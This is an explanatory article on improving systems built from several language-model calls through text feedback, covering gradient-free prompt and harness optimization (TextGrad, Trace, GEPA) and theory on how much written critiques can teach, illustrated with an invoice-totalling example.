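# Text, Structured Reports and Images as Training Signals for Systems Built on Language Models

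## Training a system without gradients

Many programs now call a language model as one of several steps. For example, one call extracts facts from a document, ordinary code sorts them or adds them up, and another call writes the reply. Researchers call such a program a compound AI system. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) define the term broadly as any modular system that makes one or more language-model calls, possibly with calls to outside tools between them, under any control flow. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools, also fit this definition.

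A system built on language models depends on both the models and the text people write for it: the prompts, the code between calls, and the rules for what each call sees. When the system makes mistakes, someone has to rewrite that text, usually by trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have tried giving this job to a language model. An evaluator examines the system's output and returns an error message, a critique, a table of test results or a rendered image, and the model uses this feedback to revise the text. How well this works depends a good deal on what the evaluator returns.

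For example, a small system totals invoices in three steps. Language model call A lists the rows of an invoice, code adds up the amounts, and language model call B writes the answer for the user. On one invoice, the system answers 1,240 instead of 1,420 because call A dropped a row for 180 that came just after a page break. The code and call B made no errors.

### What a gradient does, and why there is none here

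A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. Because every step in the chain is smooth, calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Training then moves every weight a little way against its own rate:

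new weight = old weight − step size × (∂loss/∂weight)

Suppose a model with one weight, w = 2, predicts 3w = 6 when the right answer is 9. The squared error is 9, and its derivative with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising w slightly will lower the error. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2.18 and the error falls to about 6.05. Backpropagation computes these derivatives for a deep network by multiplying together the derivatives of successive operations, so one backward pass gives the direction in which to change each of billions of weights.

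*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that training with gradients requires every connection to be differentiable. Most parts of a compound system are not. The prompt for call A is text, and no prompt lies a hundredth of the way from "list the rows" to "list the rows on every page", so there is no rate of change to compute. The code in the middle has a similar problem, since a row is either in A's list or absent from it. Developers often cannot access the model's weights either, because the model is available only through an interface that accepts and returns text. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of the 20 teams interviewed, all running agents for real users, used closed models.

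Reinforcement learning partly avoids the need for gradients. It samples many outputs, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so it only has to differentiate the model's own probabilities. But it still needs access to the model's weights, and it needs many rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one task. Agrawal and colleagues say a new task usually requires tens of thousands of them.

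Methods that learn only from scores need many runs, because a single piece of scalar feedback, such as a number or a pass/fail mark, doesn't show what to change. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) makes this point about black-box optimization in general. To find a direction for improvement, the optimizer has to try several versions and compare their scores. Two scores are enough when there is only one numeric parameter to adjust. A prompt has no numeric parameters and an enormous number of possible edits, so the optimizer changes something, runs the system again and keeps whichever version scored better.

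Scores help even less when every version fails. Ten rewordings of call B's prompt would all score zero on the invoice, because B never received the missing row, so the scores would give no reason to prefer one rewording to another. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a common method that compares attempts within a group, equal scores cancel out and learning stalls.

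### The loop

The alternative is to give a language model something to read. Systems differ in detail, but most share the same loop:

1. The artifact is the text under revision. Here it could be call A's prompt. It could also be a function, or the whole harness, meaning the code around a model that controls its inputs, tools, memory and sequence of calls.
2. The system runs on one or more tasks. Each rollout leaves an execution trace, a record of the steps and their intermediate results: A's list of rows, the sum, B's sentence.
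3. A feedback oracle, or evaluator, judges the output. A test suite, a compiler, a simulator, a person or another language model can fill this role. Whatever it returns besides the score is side information, and feedback that includes some is rich feedback.
4. The optimizer, a language model with some procedure around it, receives the artifact and the feedback, and usually some of the trace. It has to work out which part caused the failure, which is the problem of credit assignment.
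5. The optimizer writes a revision.
6. The system runs again with the revision in place, and an acceptance test decides whether to keep it.

A small enough step against a gradient lowers the loss on the data that produced it, but a sensible-sounding edit to a prompt may make performance worse. Agrawal and colleagues therefore use an acceptance test. They try each new prompt on a small batch of tasks and keep it only if the average score goes up. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps weaker candidates during the search, then picks the best scorer at the end and measures it on tasks the optimizer had no access to.

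So the bare score is still used to decide which revisions to keep, and rich feedback is used to produce revisions worth testing. Keeping only the edits that raise the score can improve a system even when the edits are random, so improvement is weak evidence that the content of the feedback helped.

### Four reports on one invoice

If the evaluator returns only "wrong" for an invoice, the optimizer has no basis for checking call A before the code or call B.

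"The total should be 1,420" is directional feedback because it indicates how the output should change, as well as that it was bad. It can still mislead an optimizer that has only the totals. Since 1,240 and 1,420 differ by two swapped digits, the optimizer may well attribute the error to a copying mistake in call B and add "copy the total carefully" to B's prompt. That edit would not help, and the execution trace would show why: the sum was already 1,240 before B received it. Even with the trace, only a comparison with the invoice can determine whether A skipped a row or misread an amount.

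The feedback "A row is missing from A's output" locates the error in A but doesn't explain its cause. A may drop rows after page breaks, rows with a blank quantity, or everything past a certain length. The likely revision is to add the instruction "include every row", which might work.

"Tell A to carry rows across page breaks" is nearly the finished edit. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) calls feedback specific if it identifies the concrete phrases in the output that need changing, and actionable if it contains a concrete action that would likely improve the output. The report of a missing row is fairly specific but recommends nothing, while the page-break instruction is actionable.

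Evaluators should not always give the instruction. An evaluator needs only the right answer to return "wrong" or the correct total, but it needs A's output and the invoice to report a missing row. It needs a correct diagnosis, perhaps from a single example, to recommend a rule about page breaks. If the real cause was a blank quantity, the optimizer will follow the instruction and try to fix something that worked.

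### One answer, or every later one

This kind of feedback can be used to improve a single answer or to improve the artifact that will handle every later task. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) calls these instance optimization and prompt optimization, and reports results for both. Revising individual solutions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions from 51% to 55%. Revising a prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a reasoning task from 77.8% to 91.9%. The new prompt, which applied to every question, told the model to list each item with its quantity before adding anything up.

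How useful a report is depends on whether the goal is to fix one output or to improve the artifact. If the user only wants this invoice fixed, "the total should be 1,420" is all the system needs. For improving the artifact, that report is nearly useless on its own, because a prompt with 1,420 written into it gets one invoice right and the others wrong. The optimizer has to extract something that also applies to invoices it has not seen. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "learning loop" for this case, where what accumulates across tasks matters more than the success of one attempt.

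### From self-correction to whole programs

Early work was mostly about retrying failed tasks. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023) had a model turn a failure signal into a written note on what went wrong, keep the note in memory, and read it before the next attempt, all without changing the model's weights. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game over a dozen rounds, while the same agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven. One version of the evaluator used for that result was a very crude rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions.

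Self-Refine, from the same month, used one model to write an answer, criticize it and rewrite it. This helped on six of seven tasks but did almost nothing for mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good. When an outside source could flag the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5%, so even a score with one bit of reliable information can be useful.

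Two months later, *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) applied written criticism to prompts that had to serve a whole task. A model received the current prompt and a handful of its errors and described the prompt's flaws. A second call edited the prompt to fix them. The paper calls these descriptions "gradients", though the method computes no derivatives. On four classification tasks, the method beat the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. It beat an undirected search, which generated a matched number of rewordings and kept the best, by only 3.9%, so most of the improvement did not require criticism. The test sets had 150 examples each, which makes the 3.9% figure less certain than the 15.3% figure.

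In 2024, Trace and TextGrad extended the idea from single prompts to systems with many parts. In 2025, GEPA used a reflective search that maintains a varied pool of prompts while a model analyzes traces and evaluator messages. It outscored a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

Work in 2026 went in two directions, one of which was to optimize the whole harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) let a coding agent browse the code, scores and execution traces of every earlier candidate. One evaluation could produce 10 million tokens of diagnostic material, whereas earlier text optimizers had worked with between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step. Lee, Nair and colleagues think the approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got good enough. By November, Hong and colleagues had raised the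 average score on six benchmarks from 58.59% to 69.48% in 15 attempts per benchmark, without changing the model. The best hand-built harness in their comparison, OpenAI's Codex, averaged 64.82%.

Gains like these can come from succeeding more reliably at tasks the system could already do sometimes. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) optimized a harness for predicting criminal charges, which raised single-attempt accuracy by 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from cases that the original harness had also solved at least once in 64 tries, and with 64 tries allowed, the advantage shrank to 3 points. But they also found a fault much like the dropped invoice row, in a question-answering harness that kept repeating the user's question as its second search query. For one question, that harness missed the page it needed in all 128 runs, while the optimized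 harness found it in 125.

The other approach is to store what the model learns from feedback in its weights. Hübotter and colleagues use the model as its own teacher. They take the predictions it makes with the feedback in its context and use them to train the same model without the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has a similar aim, which is to get good first answers when no feedback is available.

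### Few deployed systems use any of this

Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 about agents in production or pilot use. Of the 53 systems with an answer on prompt construction, 9%, or about five, used a prompt optimizer. People wrote the prompts by hand for 34% of the systems and drafted them with a language model's help for 45%. Only one of the 20 teams interviewed had explored automated optimization. The survey counts model-assisted drafting separately from the 9%, so Nie and colleagues read the figure too broadly when they cite it as covering any automated design, even simple model-assisted tuning. The 9% is also a rough estimate for that period, because the respondents lean toward the researchers' professional networks and the survey predates the harness work of 2026.

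Teams told Pan and colleagues that they wanted methods they could control and interpret. The same interviews suggest a more basic obstacle, since 75% of the teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. Compilers and test suites give coding agents quick feedback, but an insurance agent may get its feedback months later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. Without an evaluator that returns results quickly, a loop has no feedback to give the optimizer and cannot run an acceptance test.

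Nie and colleagues emphasize how hard it is to set up the optimization loop. An engineer has to decide which parts the optimizer may edit, how much of each trace to show it, and how many examples to give it at once. They found no setting that worked everywhere. When a model wrote programs to play eight Atari games, updating the programs after longer stretches of play worked better in four games, and updating after every action worked better in the other four.

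## How much a piece of feedback can teach

One way to measure how much a piece of feedback can teach is to count the explanations it rules out. For the faulty invoice, "wrong" ruled out none, while "a row is missing from A's output" ruled out all except those in which call A drops rows.

Researchers first needed a setting where the learner received only text. Until 2023, benchmarks for interactive agents either returned a numeric reward or required no learning. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) removed the numeric reward, so an agent acts, receives a comment in ordinary language, and has to use that comment to improve. The experimenter chooses whether the comment reports current performance, explains a mistake or suggests what to do next. *LLF-Bench* compares suggestions to imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions, but suggestions are easier to give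 because any user can tell a robot what to do differently, whereas showing it the right movement takes remote-control equipment.

A benchmark like this can show that one agent learns faster than another, but not how much faster an agent should learn from an explanation than from a score. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical answer.

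### Hidden rewards and text hypotheses

In their model, a learner picks one action per round from a finite set. For a prompt optimizer, an action could be a whole prompt. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees the reward, only a piece of text that may or may not reveal how well the action did.

The learner interprets the text using a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes the environment in enough detail to determine the reward and feedback for every action. For the invoice system, the core of one hypothesis is "call A drops rows that follow a page break", and the core of another is "call A drops rows with a blank quantity". One of the hypotheses is true, but the learner doesn't know which.

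A hypothesis verifier links text to hypotheses. It takes an action, the feedback on that action and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if the three are consistent or a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test because a hypothesis can pass and still be false.

They illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner calls heads, and the feedback is "match". That rules out 0, because such a coin never lands heads, but leaves both 0.1 and 0.5, even though a match is five times as likely under 0.5. If the call instead misses and the feedback includes a remark that the coin seems tail-heavy, a verifier that can interpret the remark can rule out 0.5, which a bare "miss" would not have justified.

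### What the learner has to be able to do

The guarantees rest on three assumptions.

The learner must know the reward mapping, which means it can work out how good each action would be if a given hypothesis were true. A language model acting as a judge could do this for the invoice. If it is told that A drops rows after page breaks, it should rate a prompt about page breaks above one about neat formatting. The learner does not need to know how the evaluator composes its comments.

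The learner must also have access to the verifier, which in practice means being able to read feedback and understand what it implies. For example, if a comment mentions that the missing row had a quantity of 3, the learner has to notice that this contradicts the theory about blank quantities.

Finally, the feedback must be unbiased. For every action, the true hypothesis has to fit the feedback at least as well, on average, as any other hypothesis:

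η ∈ argmin over η′ of E[ℓ(a, O, η′)], where O is feedback generated under η

Here ℓ is the verifier's penalty. The assumption allows individual comments to be wrong as long as the mistakes don't consistently favor a false hypothesis. An evaluator that blames page breaks whatever the cause would violate it, and some real evaluators do violate it. Small violations weaken the result gradually. If the true hypothesis misses the best fit by at most Δ on average, the bound gains an error term of order √Δ that accumulates each round. An error of up to δ in the reward mapping adds a term of order δT over T rounds.

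### Regret and the transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues measure a learner by its regret, the total reward it gives up by not choosing the best action from the start:

Regret(T) = Σ (best possible reward − expected reward in round t), summed over T rounds

If the best prompt earns 0.9 and the learner's first three prompts earn 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its regret is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6.

How soon a learner's regret can stop growing depends on how much the feedback on past actions reveals about the rewards of untried ones. The learner already knows roughly what a new action is worth if the hypotheses that fit all the feedback so far imply nearly the same reward for it. If they imply very different rewards, there is still something to find out. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the learner still has something to find out about each action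 after seeing the feedback on the earlier ones.

In symbols, an action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − min over η″ of E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η″)] ) ≤ ε², where O is feedback on aᵢ generated under η′

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε, where r_η(a) is the reward of a under η. The long condition means that η fits the feedback η′ would produce almost as well as anything could. If the implication fails, a is ε-transfer independent. The dimension, dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε) for a set of hypotheses H, is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-transfer independent of the ones before it.

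This adapts the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. The new version still predicts rewards, but it uses text as the evidence instead of rewards.

### Five steps, ten options each

The paper's clearest example is a hidden chain of reasoning. A learner has to reproduce a solution with L steps, choosing each step from k options, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. Five steps with 10 options each give 100,000 possible solutions. The table gives the bound on the dimension for four kinds of feedback, ignoring constants. The last column shows how many solutions remain possible after a single attempt whose first error is at step 3.

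| Feedback | Bound | 5 steps, 10 options | Solutions left after one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | k^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Position of the first error | k × L | 50 | 900 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 5 | 100 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | 1 |

A "fail" rules out only the sequence the learner tried. It gives no reason to prefer any of the others over the rest, so the learner may have to try them all.

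Suppose a problem has five steps with ten options each, and only one combination is right. The feedback "The first error is at step 3" confirms steps 1 and 2 and rules out one option for step 3. That leaves 9 options for step 3 and 10 each for steps 4 and 5, or 900 possible solutions. The learner then keeps steps 1 and 2 and tries another option at step 3. If it gets this kind of feedback after every attempt, it can fail at most nine times at each step, so it makes at most 45 failed attempts before finding the right answer.

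If the feedback also supplies the correct third step, 100 solutions remain. Each failure reveals at least one more correct step, so a learner can fail at most five times, however many options each step has. Feedback that gives the full solution ends the search after one attempt.

Xu and colleagues match these four kinds of feedback to the categories in *LLF-Bench*: reward, hindsight-negative, hindsight-positive and future-positive. Hindsight feedback is about the attempt just made, while future feedback is about what to do next.

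Message length explains little of this. A pass/fail mark can carry one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities if an attempt splits them evenly. No attempt in this problem splits them evenly, because all but one fail. The first "fail" is almost certain in advance, so it gives almost no information.

Feedback can be worth as much as the solution without recommending anything. In another example from the paper, the learner has to find a hidden string of zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each digit right or wrong. Flipping the wrong digits gives the answer, so one attempt is enough and the dimension is 1. With only a pass/fail mark, a failed attempt at a 20-digit string would rule out just one of over a million candidates. Similarly, in the reasoning problem, if the evaluator marked every step rather than only the first error, the learner could test a new option at all unsolved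 steps at once, and at most nine attempts would fail instead of 45.

The differences in the example are huge, though, because a correct step stays correct whatever the learner does with the other steps, and the learner has a complete list of options. Neither is true of prompts, since a new instruction for call A changes what call B receives, and nobody can list all the possible instructions. The numbers are best read as a ranking of the four kinds of feedback, with an explanation of why the gaps can be large.

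### Which way to move

Some feedback gives the direction of a change but not the amount, which puts it between locating an error and correcting it. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) gives "This coffee is too hot" as an example. "The temperature is not quite right" is non-directional because it names the attribute that matters but not which way to change it, while a score doesn't name an attribute at all.

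Pieces of feedback also differ in how many possible corrections they rule out. Suppose a coffee has five attributes with ten settings each, and exactly one attribute is set wrong. A low score leaves 45 possible corrections, nine for each attribute. "The temperature is not quite right" leaves nine. If the temperature is at setting 7, "Too hot" leaves only the six cooler settings, and with repeated remarks of that kind the maker can halve the remaining range each time.

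In experiments from the summer of 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tried to find the lowest point of four standard test functions of two variables. The models saw their past guesses and the resulting values. In the directional condition they also received the derivative, and in the non-directional condition they were told which variable to change. Each condition had ten trials of ten steps. With values alone, GPT-4 could improve on its earlier guesses, while GPT-3.5 often failed to find the minimum. Both did better with directional feedback, and their final answers came about as close to the minimum as those of ordinary gradient descent.

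A gain from adding text to a score doesn't prove that the text brought new information. Nie and colleagues used a separate model call to turn past guesses and their values into advice on how to change the input. This synthetic feedback was better than no feedback, though less useful than the real derivative. But the advice contained no new evidence, because it was based only on those guesses and values. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, it couldn't rule out any more hypotheses. It must have helped by spelling out something the optimizer could have inferred but didn't.

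The paper also tested prompts for writing poems with a fixed number of syllables per line. In that test, the optimizer rejected any prompt that failed to improve the score, but the rival method, Reflexion, had no such check. The optimizer's better results on poems can't, then, be credited to the feedback alone.

### When text is no harder to learn from than a score

Replacing a score with a comment can also lose information. An evaluator that only ever remarks on call B's wording gives the same feedback whether or not a row is missing from the total. Xu and colleagues call feedback discriminative if this can't happen, meaning that whenever two hypotheses imply different rewards for an action, the feedback on that action helps tell them apart. Formally, there must be a constant C such that, for every action a and every alternative η′ to the true hypothesis η,

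|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C × (expected penalty of η′ − lowest expected penalty)

Their Proposition 1 states that for discriminative feedback, the transfer eluder dimension (with the penalty scaled by C) is at most the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from rewards. The proof starts with a sequence of actions in which each one still leaves something to find out from text. Before each new action, there are two hypotheses that the text so far hasn't separated but that imply different rewards for the new action. The text would have exposed any sizable difference in earlier rewards, so the two hypotheses also roughly agree on those. A learner who saw only rewards would therefore also have something left to find out at each point, so its longest sequence is at least as long.

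The easiest way to satisfy the condition is to include the score in the report, provided the learner can read it. The comments can then add information but can't leave the learner worse off by this measure. This is a worst-case result about an ideal learner, and a language model may still do worse with a longer report if the extra text distracts it.

Feedback can be excellent without being discriminative. An expert's demonstration, for example, shows the best action but not how bad the others are. It can't separate two hypotheses that agree on the best action but differ on everything else, but a learner whose only goal is to act well doesn't need to separate them.

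### HELiX

Xu and colleagues also built an algorithm, HELiX, to show that a learner can exploit a low dimension. It works as follows:

1. HELiX starts with every hypothesis in play and takes a random action.
2. After each round, it averages the verifier's penalties for each hypothesis over all the feedback so far. It drops any hypothesis whose average exceeds the lowest by more than a set tolerance.
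3. It looks for an action that is best under every remaining hypothesis, and takes that action if there is one.
4. If there is none, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under it. Either the reward is as high as promised, or the gap gives the feedback a chance to expose the hypothesis as false.

The third step means that HELiX can stop before it has identified the correct theory. Suppose the two remaining theories about the invoice are page breaks and blank quantities. Prompting call A to include rows after page breaks and rows with blank quantities may be the best choice under either theory, in which case there is no need to find out which one is right.

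Under the three assumptions, the regret of HELiX over T rounds is at most of the order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √dim_TE

where N is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ in a way the verifier can detect, and the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Because T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. At 10,000 rounds T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. Standard methods for learning from rewards achieve √T, which is 100. The slower rate comes from assuming almost nothing about the verifier's penalty, and the authors recover √T when the penalty is a squared error. The dimension enters through its square root, so cutting it from 100,000 to 50 lowers the bound by a factor of about 45, other things being equal.

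A real language model can't go through every hypothesis, so in the practical version of HELiX, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes three that fit the history, with the best action for each. The model then scores every action under each of the three. HELiX takes an action that scores highest under all three. If no action does, it takes the one with the highest single score.

The tests used two games, each with a limit of 20 turns. In Battleship, the player tries to sink three hidden ships and is told whether each shot hit, and which ship. In Minesweeper, the player tries to uncover the safe squares. The baseline was the same model reasoning its way to one hypothesis and one action per turn. HELiX collected more reward than the baseline in both games, by a large margin in Minesweeper.

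It also used 4.0 times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of the advantage could come from the extra computation. A variant without the third step used even more tokens and did worse than the full algorithm, which suggests that looking for agreement among the hypotheses helps. Neither game tests the claim about richer feedback, because the feedback stayed the same while the algorithm changed.

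If feedback is unbiased, the true hypothesis should be among the candidates. Xu and colleagues checked this by reading through ten Battleship games and found that it was at 96% of the steps. Battleship is a favorable case because a program generates the feedback from the ships' actual positions, whereas a language model that critiques an essay has no comparable record to base its feedback on.

### Where the dimension fails as a measure

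A small dimension guarantees fast learning, but learning can also be fast when the dimension is large, because the dimension is not a lower bound on difficulty. Suppose the feedback always identifies the best action, but the rewards of all the other actions could be anything. However much feedback the learner receives, there will still be hypotheses that assign different rewards to the next untried action. The dimension is therefore infinite, but the learner can simply take the action the feedback identifies. HELiX solves this case in one step, because every remaining hypothesis has the same best action.

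The full solution in the reasoning example has a dimension of 1 only because the rewards are so simple. One solution earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so knowing the solution determines every reward. With more complex rewards, feedback that gives the answer away can have an infinite dimension, the same as random text that teaches nothing.

This happens because the dimension measures how much a learner has yet to find out about rewards, and much of that may be irrelevant to acting well. Xu and colleagues suggest that a better measure would look at the information feedback carries about the best action, but they don't say how to construct one. Engineers also can't use the dimension to compare two designs for an error report, because nobody can compute it for a real language model, whose hypotheses are whatever it happens to generate.

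### Feedback as evidence of hidden constraints

A learner that rules out hypotheses based on comments may discard the true one if it misreads a comment. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, address this problem in a more specific setting, where a user has a few hidden constraints, such as wanting a comedy from the 1990s, and rejects suggestions that violate them. The learner has a finite list of possible constraints and must find a region of answers that satisfies all the hidden ones.

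A learner can get two things from the same comment. Through falsification, it learns whether the comment contradicts the constraints it is currently testing. Through identification, it also learns a constraint that the answer violated. If the learner is testing "from the 1980s", the comment "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts that constraint and supplies the right one. The comment "I wanted a comedy" supplies a missing constraint but doesn't show whether the decade is right.

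The TRACE algorithm (unrelated to the Trace system of 2024) treats every constraint it reads in a comment as a proposal. It generates several answers that satisfy the proposed constraint and those accepted so far, and shows them to the user. TRACE rejects the proposal after a single contradiction and accepts it if it passes a fixed number of tests. The accepted constraints form a path down a tree, and the set of possible answers narrows with each step.

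With falsification alone, the learner has to guess constraints, and the number of rounds it needs grows with H, the size of the list. Under identification, that number grows instead with K/p, where K is the number of hidden constraints and p is the chance that an informative comment reveals a missing one. For three hidden constraints and a 50% chance, K/p is 6, whether the list has 60 entries or 6,000.

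The identification result needs strong conditions. The extractor may miss constraints but must never invent one, and every false constraint on the list must exclude all the best answers. The result's constants are also large. With three hidden constraints, a list of 60, a 5% chance of failure and perfect extraction, the formulas allow for 473 proposals with identification and 288 with blind search. Identification has a proven advantage only once the list reaches about 100 entries.

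Li and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. In a three-position version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, they added colors so that the list of candidates grew from 9 to 60. The average number of blind proposals per game rose from 9 to 51, and the success rate fell from 100% to 74%. With identification, the average rose from 4 to 18, and the success rate stayed at 99% or above.

The same paper has some of the most direct evidence on what a learner gains from a named constraint. On three tasks (movie recommendation and two guessing games), three prompting methods received feedback as raw text, as a bare signal of contradiction, or with the violated constraint named. Every method did best on every task when the feedback named the constraint. In movie recommendation, Reflexion succeeded 26% of the time with raw text and 42% with named constraints. The bare signal beat raw text in seven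 of the nine comparisons, although it carries less information. In one of the exceptions, a game of twenty questions, Self-Refine dropped from 73% with raw text to 19% with the bare signal.

So having the information somewhere in the text was often not enough for these methods. They all ran on Qwen3-4B, which is a small model. A stronger model might extract the constraint without help.

Testing constraints before accepting them also mattered. In movie recommendation, TRACE succeeded 90% of the time, while the best method that accepted every extracted constraint immediately succeeded 23% of the time. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted constraints with false ones, TRACE still succeeded 60% of the time and the other method 8%. These figures depend on a reliable way to detect contradictions. In a separate test of the version that uses only falsification, replacing the rule-based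 detector with a language model cut the share of runs that found an acceptable answer from 57% to 21%.

A model can also know the constraints and still give a bad answer. In a travel-planning task, Qwen3-4B found all the user's requirements in 84% of cases, and the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 86%. But Qwen3-4B's final plans passed every check in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Better feedback about the requirements would have helped the smaller model very little.

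### What misleading language costs

Another way to limit the damage from a bad comment is to let it influence the next choice without ruling anything out. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) uses this approach to help a person choose a language model. In each round, the user compares answers from two models and may add a remark such as "I need a cheap model". CUPID estimates how much the user would like each model and adds an allowance for uncertainty, so that models it has little information about also get a chance. An auxiliary language model selects the models that fit the remark, and CUPID gives those models a capped bonus.

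The effect on regret depends on the language margin κ, which is the bonus of the truly best model minus the largest bonus of any other model. In a simplified version with one fixed objective, the regret in a round is at most

max(0, uncertainty about the chosen model − κ)

where the uncertainty is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible value of that model. The reasoning takes one step. CUPID picks a worse model only if that model's optimistic estimate plus its bonus is at least as high as the best model's. A larger bonus for the best model makes such a mistake possible only when the loss is smaller.

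The bound falls when the remark favors the best model, making κ positive, and rises by the size of the margin when the remark favors a different model, making κ negative. In this sense misleading language does only additive harm, but the harm recurs in every round with a misleading remark. A margin of −0.05 in each of 10,000 rounds adds 500 to the bound, while √T, which governs the usual regret, is 100. CUPID is meant for short sessions, and over ten rounds the same margin adds 0.5.

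Because of how κ is defined, the bound also doesn't account for a common kind of useful remark. For example, "I need a cheap model" may fit the best model and five others. All six then get the same bonus, so κ is zero and the bound doesn't improve, even though the remark has steered the search away from every expensive model. The full bound also has a term for the system's uncertainty about what the user cares about. That term shrinks as the comparisons accumulate.

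The measured benefit of language was modest. Nguyen and colleagues ran CUPID with and without remarks in four setups, each with five simulated users choosing among 25 models. Both versions found a suitable model every time. Remarks cut the average number of rounds from 4.2 to 2.2 in one setup, from 3.4 to 2.4 in another, by less in the third, and not at all in the fourth. In a separate test with adversarial, unchanging or meaningless remarks, CUPID still chose better models than two rival methods, at lower cost. That comparison doesn't measure how much the bad remarks worsened CUPID's results.

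## Tracing a complaint about the output back to the part at fault

When a learner takes a single action, a comment on it clearly concerns that action. In a system with several parts, the comment is usually about the final output, while the text that needs editing is in an earlier part. For example, a customer who receives the wrong total complains about the reply, which came from call B, although the error occurred in call A.

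Trace and TextGrad, both from 2024, use different methods to trace a complaint about the output back through a system. Trace records the intermediate results and shows them to a language model all at once. TextGrad works backward from the output and has a language model write a new comment at every link between one value and the next.

### Optimization with Trace Oracle

Trace rests on a general description of the problem that Cheng and colleagues call Optimization with Trace Oracle, or OPTO. An OPTO problem is a triple (Θ, ω, T):

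- Θ, the parameter space, is the set of choices open to the optimizer. For the invoice system, one choice θ is a particular pair of prompts for calls A and B. Parameters can also be functions or numbers.
- ω, the context, is a fixed text that explains how to use the feedback, such as "Minimize a loss function" or "Follow the feedback".
- T, the trace oracle, runs the system with a given θ and returns a pair, τ = (f, g).

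In this pair, f is the feedback on one output, which can be a score, an error message or a sentence. The execution trace is g, in the form of a graph. Each node is a value, and arrows run from inputs to whatever the system computed from them. For the invoice, the graph is:

(invoice, prompt A) → rows → sum

(sum, prompt B) → reply

The trace can make even a bare score useful. Suppose the goal is to make z as large as possible by changing x, and a run with x = −1 produces z = 6. The score gives no reason to raise x rather than lower it. An example from Cheng and colleagues adds this trace:

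a = bar(x), y = a + b, z = a × y, where a = 2, b = 1 and y = 3

A note describes "bar" as negative scaling, and "bar" turned −1 into 2, so it presumably multiplies by −2. Then z = 4x² − 2x, whose derivative at x = −1 is −10, so lowering x slightly will raise z.

Prompts have no derivatives, but the trace helps in a similar way. With g, the optimizer can look for the first value that doesn't follow from its inputs. In the invoice example, that value is A's list of rows. So "wrong" plus the trace can be as informative as "a row is missing from A's output", as long as the model can make that check.

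How much g helps depends on how the developer divides the program into operations. If the whole invoice system counts as one operation, g shows only the invoice, the prompts and the reply, so the optimizer again has to guess which part is at fault. If every line of code is a separate operation, the useful values are hard to find among the trivial ones. Cheng and colleagues recommend about as much detail as a whiteboard diagram of the system.

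### Trace's backward pass

Trace takes the following steps to connect the feedback to the parameters:

1. It runs the program and records every value along with its inputs.
2. It attaches f to the output and starts there.
3. It goes through the nodes in reverse order, reaching each one only after all the nodes that used its value.
4. At each node, it merges the subgraphs that came from later nodes and adds the node and its direct inputs. It passes the merged subgraph to those inputs, along with an unchanged copy of f.

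At the end, each parameter has the original feedback and the part of the graph through which that parameter could have affected the output. Together these parts form the minimal subgraph, which contains the parameters, the output, every value on a path between them, and the direct inputs to those values.

In the invoice system, prompt B receives f along with the sum, the reply and its own text. Prompt A receives the same f with all six values. If the developer had made only prompt B editable, the minimal subgraph would leave out the invoice and the rows. The optimizer could still verify that B copied the sum correctly, but it couldn't find the missing row or fix the prompt that caused it.

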